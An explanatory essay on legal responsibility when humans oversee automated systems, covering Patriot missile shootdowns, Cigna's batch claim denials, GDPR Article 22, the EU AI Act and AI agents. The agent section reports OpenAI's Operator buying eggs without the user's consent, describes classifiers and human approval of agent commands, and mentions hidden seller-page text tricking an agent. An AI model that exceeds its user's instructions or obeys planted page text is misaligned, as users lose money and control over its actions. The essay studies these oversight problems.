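A war crime requires a guilty state of mind. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, meaning that the accused meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but not carelessness. An operator who has four seconds to cancel and honestly believes the airliner is an incoming missile is therefore not a war criminal. Prosecutors have a much stronger case if she recognises the airliner and deliberately lets her own missile continue, but they would still have to prove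 that she had a duty to stop it and could have done so in time.

The operator's commander may also be responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is guilty if she had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits machines badly because it requires a subordinate to commit a crime. Patriot has no intent, so it can't commit one, and punishing it would be pointless. A commander who learns that her battery mistakes airliners for missiles, and leaves it in automatic mode anyway, could still be guilty for her own decision. But prosecutors would have to prove intent or, in some courts, recklessness, which is harder than proving that she should have known.

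A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. So it is the obvious party to pay when the crew had no real chance to cancel, but a victim's government still has to show that the state broke a rule, and it may have no court to hear the case. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people on board. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Some families had also sued the US government and companies that built the ship's air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed their claims because American law bars such lawsuits over combat, so those families never got to make the kind of defective-design argument that succeeded against Tesla.

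### Whether a few seconds amount to meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what makes control meaningful. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an influential answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- *Tracking.* The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
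- *Tracing.* At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that they are morally responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a cancel button. The Tornado shooting failed the tracking condition because everyone involved wanted to spare friendly aircraft, but the system classified the aircraft by its flight path and a missing radio reply. The F/A-18 shooting also raises a problem with tracing, because the officer whose order caused the launch did not understand what the order would do.

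Having a few seconds to veto a launch can improve tracking if the supervisor has time to act on information that the software lacks, such as a friendly jet's report moments earlier that its IFF is broken. Without that information, the veto adds almost nothing. A weapon with no veto might meet both conditions if its commander understood it well and used it only where no friendly or civilian aircraft could be. The weakness of this account is that the person who understands the system may be a designer who left the project years earlier. The designer may bear some moral responsibility, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that they intended a particular death.

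Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, describe two imaginary weapons that choose their targets within limits set by people. Nobody can override Weapon A once those limits are set. The operator of Weapon B can veto an attack but has very little time to do so, and they ask whether a human really controls it. They then suppose that Weapon B attacks beyond its intended targets during a battle with an enemy weapon that has no such restraint. The operator must decide whether stopping Weapon B would leave her own side defenceless.

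If the operator needs six seconds to work this out and has only two, she has no more control over Weapon B than over Weapon A. But an inquiry into Weapon B will find someone who could have pressed a button, as the Army board did after White's death. An operator who approves strikes by reflex has no more control either. Firlej and Taeihagh quote American diplomats who argued that such an operator exercises "little, if any, judgment".

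### Deciding in advance

If there is no time to think during an attack, people could do the thinking beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents patients use to state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would first test a weapon in training and simulations, slowing down its decisions so that they could examine each one. They would then set out what it may do in what circumstances, and who is accountable. After an incident, investigators could compare the weapon's behaviour with the directive.

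This would move the legal question to a time when somebody had time to choose. A commander who signed a careless directive could hardly argue that the battle moved too fast, for much the same reason that Decina could not use his seizure as a defence.

But an advance decision can fail if the predictions behind it are wrong. The criteria in Patriot's software were also an advance decision, and they contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew because they did not suit the war in which the Army used them. Devitt accepts that we do not yet know whether autonomous weapons are predictable enough, and she leaves the legal form and limits of a directive for others to work out. The medical comparison is also weak because patients consent to risks to themselves, whereas a commander's directive mostly endangers other people, who have no say in it.

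### American policy and the Geneva talks

US policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It exempts some supervised weapons from an extra review by senior officials. These include weapons that defend staffed bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle one by one. Firlej and Taeihagh found that the 2012 version gave no specific guidance on when an operator should override a weapon.

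International rules are at an early stage. On 21 November 2026, the countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva that a group of experts would draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The countries will not decide whether the text is binding until the drafting is finished. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

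The meaning of control is also unsettled. The CCW GGE LAWS (2025) rolling text, an experts' draft from December 2025, refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to a UN transcript, Turkey said during later talks that such wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

Whether the rules apply to Patriot could depend on how they define an autonomous weapon. The UN guidance that JURIST cites describes weapons that engage targets "without human intervention", which might exclude a battery whose crew can cancel an engagement. The Pentagon's definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. If the Geneva text excludes them, a government could exempt a weapon by adding a veto that nobody has time to use.

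## Officials, doctors and lenders who can reject a computer's decision

A Patriot crew may have only seconds to act because a missile is on its way. Reviewers, such as benefits officers, bank clerks and doctors who check insurance claims, could in principle spend an hour on every decision a computer proposes, but they usually run short of time because their employers give them too many. Much of the law on reviewers therefore concerns whether a decision still counts as a human one if the person who signed it barely looked at it.

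### How many mistakes a reviewer can catch

Suppose, with invented figures, that a computer recommends whether to stop people's housing benefit, and an official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The computer is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. The official has six hours a day for this work, needs 12 minutes to read a file properly, and spots 80 per cent of the mistakes in the files she reads. She can therefore read 360 ÷ 12 = 30 files a day, and

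mistakes caught = files read × 5% × 80%

| Cases per day | Average time per case | Mistakes by the computer | Mistakes she catches | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 minutes | 1.5 | 1.2 | 80% |
| 120 | 3 minutes | 6 | 1.2 | 20% |
| 600 | 36 seconds | 30 | 1.2 | 4% |
| 18,000 | 1.2 seconds | 900 | 1.2 | 0.1% |

Beyond 30 cases a day, extra cases bring more mistakes, but she catches no more of them. The calculation slightly understates how many she would catch because it assumes that she learns nothing from files she only skims. She would also do better if the computer flagged doubtful cases. If half the mistakes were among 30 flagged cases, the official with 120 cases would catch 2.4 of the six.

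The override rate is the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects. For the official with 120 cases it is 1 per cent, although she ought to reject 5 per cent. A low override rate can mean that the computer is nearly always right or that nobody is reading the files. Somebody has to check a sample of the decisions independently to find out which.

Clerks in Poland's job centres overrode a computer's decisions at about the same rate. Under a 2014 reform, a program sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the program used 24 pieces of data, including age, gender, disability and answers that staff had to fit into preset options. About 30 per cent of people were put in the third profile, meant for those with the most serious difficulties, and in practice job centres offered them little. Clerks could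 reject the program's choice, but early statistics indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

Most of the clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. A clerk who overrode the computer would have to defend her own judgement, while one who accepted its result could point to the score. *How context matters* (2025), a journal article on the oversight of automated decisions in welfare offices, notes that earlier research had focused on the cognitive limits of staff. Training clerks to trust the computer less would not help one who has spotted a mistake but thinks it safer to keep quiet.

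The statistics don't show how many profiles were wrong. But in the government's evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed, which makes it unlikely that staff agreed with 99 per cent of its results. That figure is also an average, and clerks in some offices treated the score as only one part of their assessment. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 on the unrelated ground that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it used. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

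### Cigna's batches of denials

The last row of the table uses a figure from a real case. In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum on how the health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". According to company documents and former employees, it worked like this:

1. Cigna made a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each.
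2. After a patient had a test, a computer compared the claim with the list.
3. If the test did not match the diagnosis, the computer marked the claim for denial.
4. A medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.
5. Cigna sent the patient a letter with the doctor's signature, and the patient could appeal.

The documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do fifty. At the average speed,

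total time for all the doctors = 300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 100 hours

For comparison, Cigna's target in early 2022 was four minutes for a prior authorisation (a decision made before treatment), according to a later article republished by PNHP, a campaign group of American doctors. Some medical directors complained that even this was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of nearly 60 full-time doctors over the two months.

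Cigna had a financial reason not to have staff review each claim. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay for a small test. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim, which is less than an ordinary review would cost. If these figures are right, the denials saved money only because nobody reviewed them individually.

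PxDx formally has an approval design, because no claim is denied until a doctor signs. But when one signature covers fifty claims, it works like a cancel design for each patient, because a claim is denied unless the doctor singles it out.

Cigna disputes much of this account. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and said it used the process to speed up payment for common, low-cost tests and to determine whether services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, the company said that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a denial. If a claim fails a simple and medically sound rule, a doctor may need little time to confirm it.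 But 1.2 seconds is barely enough to read the two codes, so Cigna's account depends heavily on whether it can show that the figure is wrong.

Cigna also told ProPublica that it reviewed these claims after treatment, so nobody went without care, and its lawyers stress that patients could appeal. An appeal gives the company more time to correct a mistake, but the patient has to pursue it. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials in place whether they were right or wrong.

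Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The first doctor's haste may not have caused the wrong result, since the second doctor made the same mistake after reviewing the case. As in *Bolitho*, showing that a reviewer failed to look doesn't prove that the failure caused the outcome.

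### The California lawsuit

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California, but they did not sue the doctors who signed the denials. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At that stage a judge considers only whether the claims are plausible (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025), so Drozd generally had to assume that the patients' allegations were true.

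| What the patients claimed | Result in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cigna owed them the benefits it had refused | Dismissed, because they had not identified terms in their plans that covered the treatment |
| Cigna breached its duties under federal law on employee benefit plans by leaving medical decisions to PxDx | Went ahead for three of the six patients |
| Cigna broke a California law that only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary | Went ahead for two |

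The other three patients dropped out of the last two claims because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases, and the patients offered no evidence in reply.

The patients said their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Drozd held that the plans could not reasonably mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On the California law, he added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a claim allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

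A patient may therefore be able to challenge how Cigna made a decision without proving that the decision was wrong. The patients want the court to stop Cigna from handling claims this way and to make it give up money it gained. They can no longer sue for the refused benefits, because they chose not to make the amendments that claim needed.

One of the three remaining patients left the case by agreement on 12 August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Of the other two, Samantha Dababneh has both surviving claims and Randall Rentsch has only the federal one. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the patients ask the court by 29 October 2026 to let them represent everyone in their position, and that written arguments continue until March 2027. An earlier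 order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The court has not yet decided how long the doctors really spent or whether Cigna broke the law. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

The case is unlikely to settle what the doctors are responsible for. A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds knows she has not read them, whereas a driver who misses a warning may not know there was one, so the doctor's conduct looks more deliberate. But if the company designed the process, set the pace and told her it was lawful, a court or medical regulator would have good reason to look at the company first. A former Cigna official told ProPublica that the company's lawyers had approved the idea.

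### When a decision counts as a human one

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation addresses the same problem more generally. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, there must be safeguards, which usually include the person's right to have a human review the decision, to give their side and to contest the result.

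The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a human. If a clerk takes a real part in refusing the loan, Article 22 does not apply and the applicant loses those safeguards. European data-protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines adopted in 2018, which said that a "token gesture" is not enough. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

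In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score, and the company gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it had made no decision about her, because the bank decides whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA could say it hadn't refused the loan.

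So a decision is not necessarily human just because a bank employee signs it. The German court that referred the case had noted that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. How often a bank departs from the score can therefore become legal evidence, although the Court of Justice did not say how often it must do so. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to four bank clerks in the EU.

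| What the clerk does | Is there a solely automated decision? |
|---|---|
| Signs a list of 500 refusals without opening the files | Yes |
| Opens each file but almost always follows the score | Probably, because the score itself is likely to count as the decision |
| Weighs the score against income and savings, and often departs from it | Probably not |
| Looks at a refusal only after the applicant complains | Yes; her review is a safeguard that comes afterwards |

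The second clerk's case is the hardest. If she follows the score because she has checked it and agrees, it seems odd to say that no human decided. The ruling makes more sense as a way to ensure that somebody has to explain the score than as a description of her reasoning. Schwemer and Koivisto, two legal scholars, write in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) that it remains unclear what a human is supposed to add under Article 22, and whether a human's mere presence is thought to make somebody accountable.

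Britain had the same Article 22 until February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the regulation replaced it. A decision there now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to predict, for example, a person's health or reliability. The articles don't define "meaningful" any further or set a minimum review time per case, but ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't qualify.

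Britain has also relaxed the rule itself. An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically as long as it tells the people affected and lets them respond, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. If a court found that an insurer's doctors were not meaningfully involved in a system like PxDx, a British insurer would therefore have more to lose than a lender would from a similar finding about its staff.

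British officials also have a duty that applies whether or not a computer is involved. In 1976, when the House of Lords decided a dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council over plans for the area's schools, Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. An official who stops someone's benefit because of a score alone may well fail this test. But judges normally let officials decide how much to investigate, and step in only if that choice was unreasonable. If the claimant wins, the authority usually has to decide again. The official does not have to pay damages, and the duty does not bind banks or private insurers.

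### What the maker, the employer and the reviewer each have to do

The EU's AI Act sets out who must make oversight work for "high-risk" systems, which include programs that assess people for loans, jobs and public benefits. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that a reviewer can disregard, override or reverse their output, and can halt them safely with a stop button or similar control. The housing-benefit official could override a decision to save one claimant, or stop the program to protect everyone still in the queue. The design must also enable her to remain aware of automation bias.

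Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer.

| | Main duties | Penalty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and explain its limits in the instructions | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Organisation using it | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; follow the instructions; monitor the system and keep its logs; tell people that it is using AI to make or help make decisions about them | The same |
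| Individual reviewer | None of her own under these two articles if she is an employee | None |

As the last row shows, the Act requires a reviewer's employer to equip her for the job, but does not make her answerable for the computer. Any legal duty she has comes from elsewhere, such as her contract, professional rules or the law of negligence. This is different for a self-employed doctor who buys a diagnostic program, because she is both the reviewer and the deployer.

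Neither article sets how much time a reviewer should have for each case. An official with 120 cases a day could have excellent training, full authority and a working override button, and still miss four mistakes in five. "Necessary support" could include enough time, and the TechDispatch paper from the EU's data protection supervisor recommends that organisations provide it, but does not offer a legal interpretation. The Act does require a second reviewer in one situation. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This helps only if they look at different evidence or judge it independently. Two Patriot batteries in Iraq, for example, reported the same nonexistent missile.

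These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, recruitment and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act might not cover some of the systems in this section, because it excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. PxDx and the Polish scoring system were arguably programs of this kind. Cigna's claim that PxDx is not an algorithm would not settle whether the Act applies, but a European insurer could similarly argue that its program is not AI. That argument would be weaker under data-protection law, which covers automated decisions however simple the program is.

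### Who pays for a wrong decision

Someone refused a loan because of a faulty score usually loses money or an opportunity. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies only to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, won't help her because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. Her best claim may be under data-protection law. If the lender or the scoring company broke that law and harmed her as a result, it must compensate her for financial loss and distress unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. She would claim against the organisation that controls the data, so the clerk who signed the refusal does not normally have to pay.

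The directive is much more useful to patients. Suppose a program marks a scan as clear, a radiologist signs the report in a few seconds, and both have missed a tumour. The delay in treatment costs the patient €200,000. If the program was defective and the defect contributed to her injury, the directive lets her recover the whole €200,000 from its maker, even if someone else was also at fault. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla had to pay only its own share of the compensation. The program's maker might then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

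A maker therefore can't reduce what it owes the patient by saying in the instructions that a doctor must check every result. It could still argue that the program was not defective because it was reasonably safe when doctors used it as intended. A court would then have to consider how doctors actually use it, since the directive takes reasonably foreseeable use into account. For example, if every hospital gives its radiologists ten seconds per scan, the maker can probably foresee that they will use the program under that time limit.

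The patient could also sue the hospital for the radiologist's carelessness, but only under national negligence law. The proposed AI liability directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would probably not have helped her. Its introductory text said the directive did not need to cover harm from a human assessment in which the AI only gave information or advice, so a radiologist's signature, even a hasty one, might have excluded her case.

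### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy (not the Marc Green who wrote about the Uber crash), thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and compared what they required of reviewers with research on what reviewers can do. He found that people are mostly unable to do the job. They defer to bad advice, reject good advice, and sometimes add biases of their own. He also argues that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. A government that would hesitate to let a computer cut people's benefits may go ahead if an official has to sign off, and when things go wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the official.

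In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner, who studies technology and human rights, uses the term "quasi-automation" for adding a human to an otherwise automatic process as little more than a rubber stamp. His examples are people in self-driving cars, police who search air travellers flagged by a computer, and moderators who remove Facebook posts. He argues that in each case the human can be held liable for an outcome the system controls. His criteria for judging whether a person's role is real include how much time she has, her qualifications, the information she sees and whether she has the authority to change the result.

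The reviewers' poor record is not enough reason to remove them. Michigan's fraud-detection system was wrong about half as often when a human took part, so many people would probably have been worse off without human review. Green doesn't propose simply removing humans either. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its reviewers can do what it says they will do, before the public or its representatives approve the system.

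The Cigna case suggests another reply, which is that a rule requiring human review can expose a rubber stamp as well as disguise one. California's rule that a doctor must decide did not stop Cigna from using PxDx, much as Green would predict, but it gave patients a legal argument they would not have had if the law let a computer deny claims. Cigna's own record of how fast its doctors worked, if accurate, is now evidence that they did not review anything. This depends on somebody finding out, and according to the complaint, Rentsch learned how Cigna had handled his claims from ProPublica's article, about five years after the last denial.

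Green's demand for evidence would deal with this better, because the agency would have to measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes before it started. But conditions can change after the test. An agency could run a trial in which officials have 12 minutes per file and catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, then win approval and quadruple their caseload. An approval would need to include a maximum caseload and lapse if managers exceeded it.

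Schwemer and Koivisto think EU law trusts humans too readily, which can protect bad practices just because people carry them out, and can make lawmakers overlook improvements from well-designed automation. The computer's unaided decision may sometimes be better. For example, a reviewer who overrides 20 per cent of an accurate program's decisions might add more mistakes than she removes.

Reviewers could also check a random sample of cases thoroughly, which would be more useful than approving every case. Suppose the official with 120 cases a day reads 30 chosen at random instead of nominally checking them all. Over 20 working days she reads 600 files and finds about 24 mistakes. That corrects only a fifth of the computer's errors, the same as before, but she now has good evidence that at least 4 per cent of its decisions are probably wrong, and perhaps that most of the mistakes involve single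 mothers or people who have recently moved. She can use that evidence to ask for the program to be fixed or switched off, which would help people whose files she never opened. The TechDispatch paper recommends sampling and audits of this kind. The sampled cases would get a real human decision, but the other 90 each day would be automated, and under Article 22 the agency would have to disclose this and provide the safeguards.

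## AI agents that act unless the user stops them

People who use AI agents can give themselves more to review than they can manage, whereas a benefits official may have more files than she can read because her manager sends her too many. An agent that browses, shops, sends messages and runs code takes too many small steps for its user to consider each one. Makers therefore let most steps go ahead unless the user interrupts, require approval for some, and prohibit a few.

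### How two products divide up actions

In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. According to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026), each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask before each action by default. Since August 2026 new sessions on several of its plans have started in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier checks each action (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

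| | Dots | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead unless the user interrupts | Background research with read-only tools; other work the user has allowed | Actions the classifier judges safe |
| Waits for approval | Purchases; actions that need approval under the user's "Custom Rules" | Some blocked actions; every action that needs permission, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session |
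| Off limits to the agent | Changing passwords; actions the user's rules forbid | Sending code or secrets to outsiders |

The first row describes a cancel design without the dam program's countdown. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the user can pause a dot at any time, but she has to be watching to know there is something to stop. A command can also finish in a fraction of a second, so pausing the agent will often prevent only the next step.

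Purchases get more protection. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment feature that hides the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan.

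An earlier OpenAI agent showed why a fingerprint check is useful. In February 2025 Operator "went rogue", in the words of AARP, an American organisation for older people, and spent $31 of a newspaper columnist's money on a dozen eggs. A model can fail to follow an instruction to ask first, but it can't supply its user's fingerprint. However, Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so the check may not always apply to every purchase.

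Irreversible actions are rare but hard to define. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that use its models, and found that 0.8 per cent (about 8,000), such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions and could not always tell whether one was real or part of a test. Whether a command does irreversible harm also depends on the circumstances. Discarding changes to a program matters little if the user has saved them elsewhere, so Claude Code's classifier checks for unsaved work before it allows such a command.

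### What approval rates can show

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports an almost identical rate, 97.1 per cent in a one-week sample, for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 13.4 per cent of Kiro's start with a similar setting.

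A 97 per cent approval rate is as ambiguous as the benefits official's low override rate. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes before starting a job, so they evidently don't approve everything. This is some evidence that they read the requests, but a user may reject a plan only because she prefers another approach, which doesn't show that she would recognise a dangerous command.

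Anthropic tested that directly. It told the 1,053 people it hired that they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The table, calculated from the published totals, compares their answers with the classifier's.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
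|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89 per cent. Adding the people's refusals to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. People also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This resembles the decline in vigilance that Mackworth found in the 1940s.

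Anthropic sells the product that did well. Real users may also be more careful than the testers, who had none of their own files at risk. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic checks are better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead. In auto mode, the user may never see those commands.

Interruptions are another sign that users are supervising an agent. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions' experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work. The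 Decoder, a technology news site, emphasises that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Users' reasons for interrupting Claude make interruptions weaker evidence of safety. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 per cent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions show that the user was present, but not that they were looking for danger. An uninterrupted turn is even weaker evidence, since the user may have been watching and satisfied, or may have been away. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1 per cent lasted more than 45 minutes.

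In court, these figures would be better evidence about an agent's maker than about any one user. They can't prove that a particular user failed to read a request. But a maker that knows its customers approve nearly everything, and less carefully as the day goes on, can't easily argue that it relied on their approval to prevent harm.

### Contracts that nobody read

American law covered contracts made by software well before AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, is in force in every state except New York. Section 14 allows two programs to make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A user therefore can't get out of a purchase just because her agent made it while she was asleep.

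Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake she made while dealing with the other side's automated system, if the system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. Once she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the other side that she didn't mean to be bound and take reasonable steps to return what she received. She must also not have benefited from it. For example, if she types 11 instead of 1 and a shop's website charges her at once, without showing the order for confirmation, she can cancel, and the shop's terms can't take that right away.

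This rule fits AI agents badly because it covers an error "made by the individual". If her agent orders eleven, she hasn't mistyped anything. Her lawyer could argue that if the agent's purchases count as hers, so do its mistakes, but a court might well answer that the section protects people only from their own slips. She could still rely on the ordinary law of mistake, particularly if the seller knew the order was wrong.

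No court appears to have decided who bears the loss when a consumer's AI agent buys or deletes something after the user fails to cancel the action. The nearest cases concern simpler software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), automated programs had traded cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on Quoine's platform. Singapore's highest court held that Quoine was wrong to reverse the trades. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew, because the program itself had no knowledge.

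In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for the misleading advice it gave. Neither case involved a person who could have cancelled the machine's action.

### When an agent causes harm

If an agent deletes a client's files or sends a damaging message, the person harmed may sue for negligence. California's AB 316, a 2025 law that took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that somebody else was at fault. The person suing must still prove the rest of the claim.

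It is harder to decide what a careful user would have done. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should use objective standards, such as reasonable care, because AI programs have no intentions for a court to examine. Such standards prevent people from escaping liability by delegating to a machine, but they don't settle how much care to expect from someone who can't predict the machine's next step. *Acting with AI* (2026) favours examining how the person and the system interacted, which would have a court look at the permissions, the notices and the log.

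Users often make their clearest choice before the agent starts. Someone who turns off every permission check on a computer that holds a client's only copy of its accounts has taken an obvious risk, which is a form of prior fault. A user who kept the maker's default settings and went to a meeting is much harder to criticise, especially if the maker advertised that users could leave the agent unattended.

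### Ten seconds' notice to an empty room

Suppose a woman in California asks her AI agent to deal with her broken dishwasher, then goes for a walk. The agent chooses a $900 model and shows "Buying in 10 seconds" on her phone, with a cancel button. Nobody presses it, so the agent buys the dishwasher, which turns out to be too wide for her kitchen. Unlike this invented agent, ChatGPT Wallet would have waited for her approval.

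If she looks at her phone for a moment once every 30 minutes, and the notice arrives at a random time, then

chance that she sees it in time = 10 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 0.6%

Her silence is therefore almost no evidence that she agreed, but the seller doesn't need to rely on it because the contract can form without her review. The table shows how claims would probably turn out.

| What happened | Can she cancel the sale? | Her case against the agent's developer |
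|---|---|---|
| She told the agent to buy whatever seemed best | Probably not | Weak, unless the choice was plainly unreasonable |
| She told it to ask before buying | Probably not, unless the seller knew or should have known | Stronger, because it ignored her instruction |
| She saw the countdown and let it run out | No | Very weak |
| Hidden text on the seller's own page tricked the agent | Probably, because the seller deceived her | Depends on how well it guarded against such tricks |

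Section 10 is unlikely to help her in the first two cases. The countdown came from her own agent, so it doesn't count as the seller's system giving her a chance to correct the order. If the seller's checkout showed a summary before payment, the seller did offer that chance, although only the agent saw it. Her best remedy is the seller's returns policy, and she may have to pay to return the dishwasher. A seller that bans AI agents, as Steele reports some do, might cancel the order.

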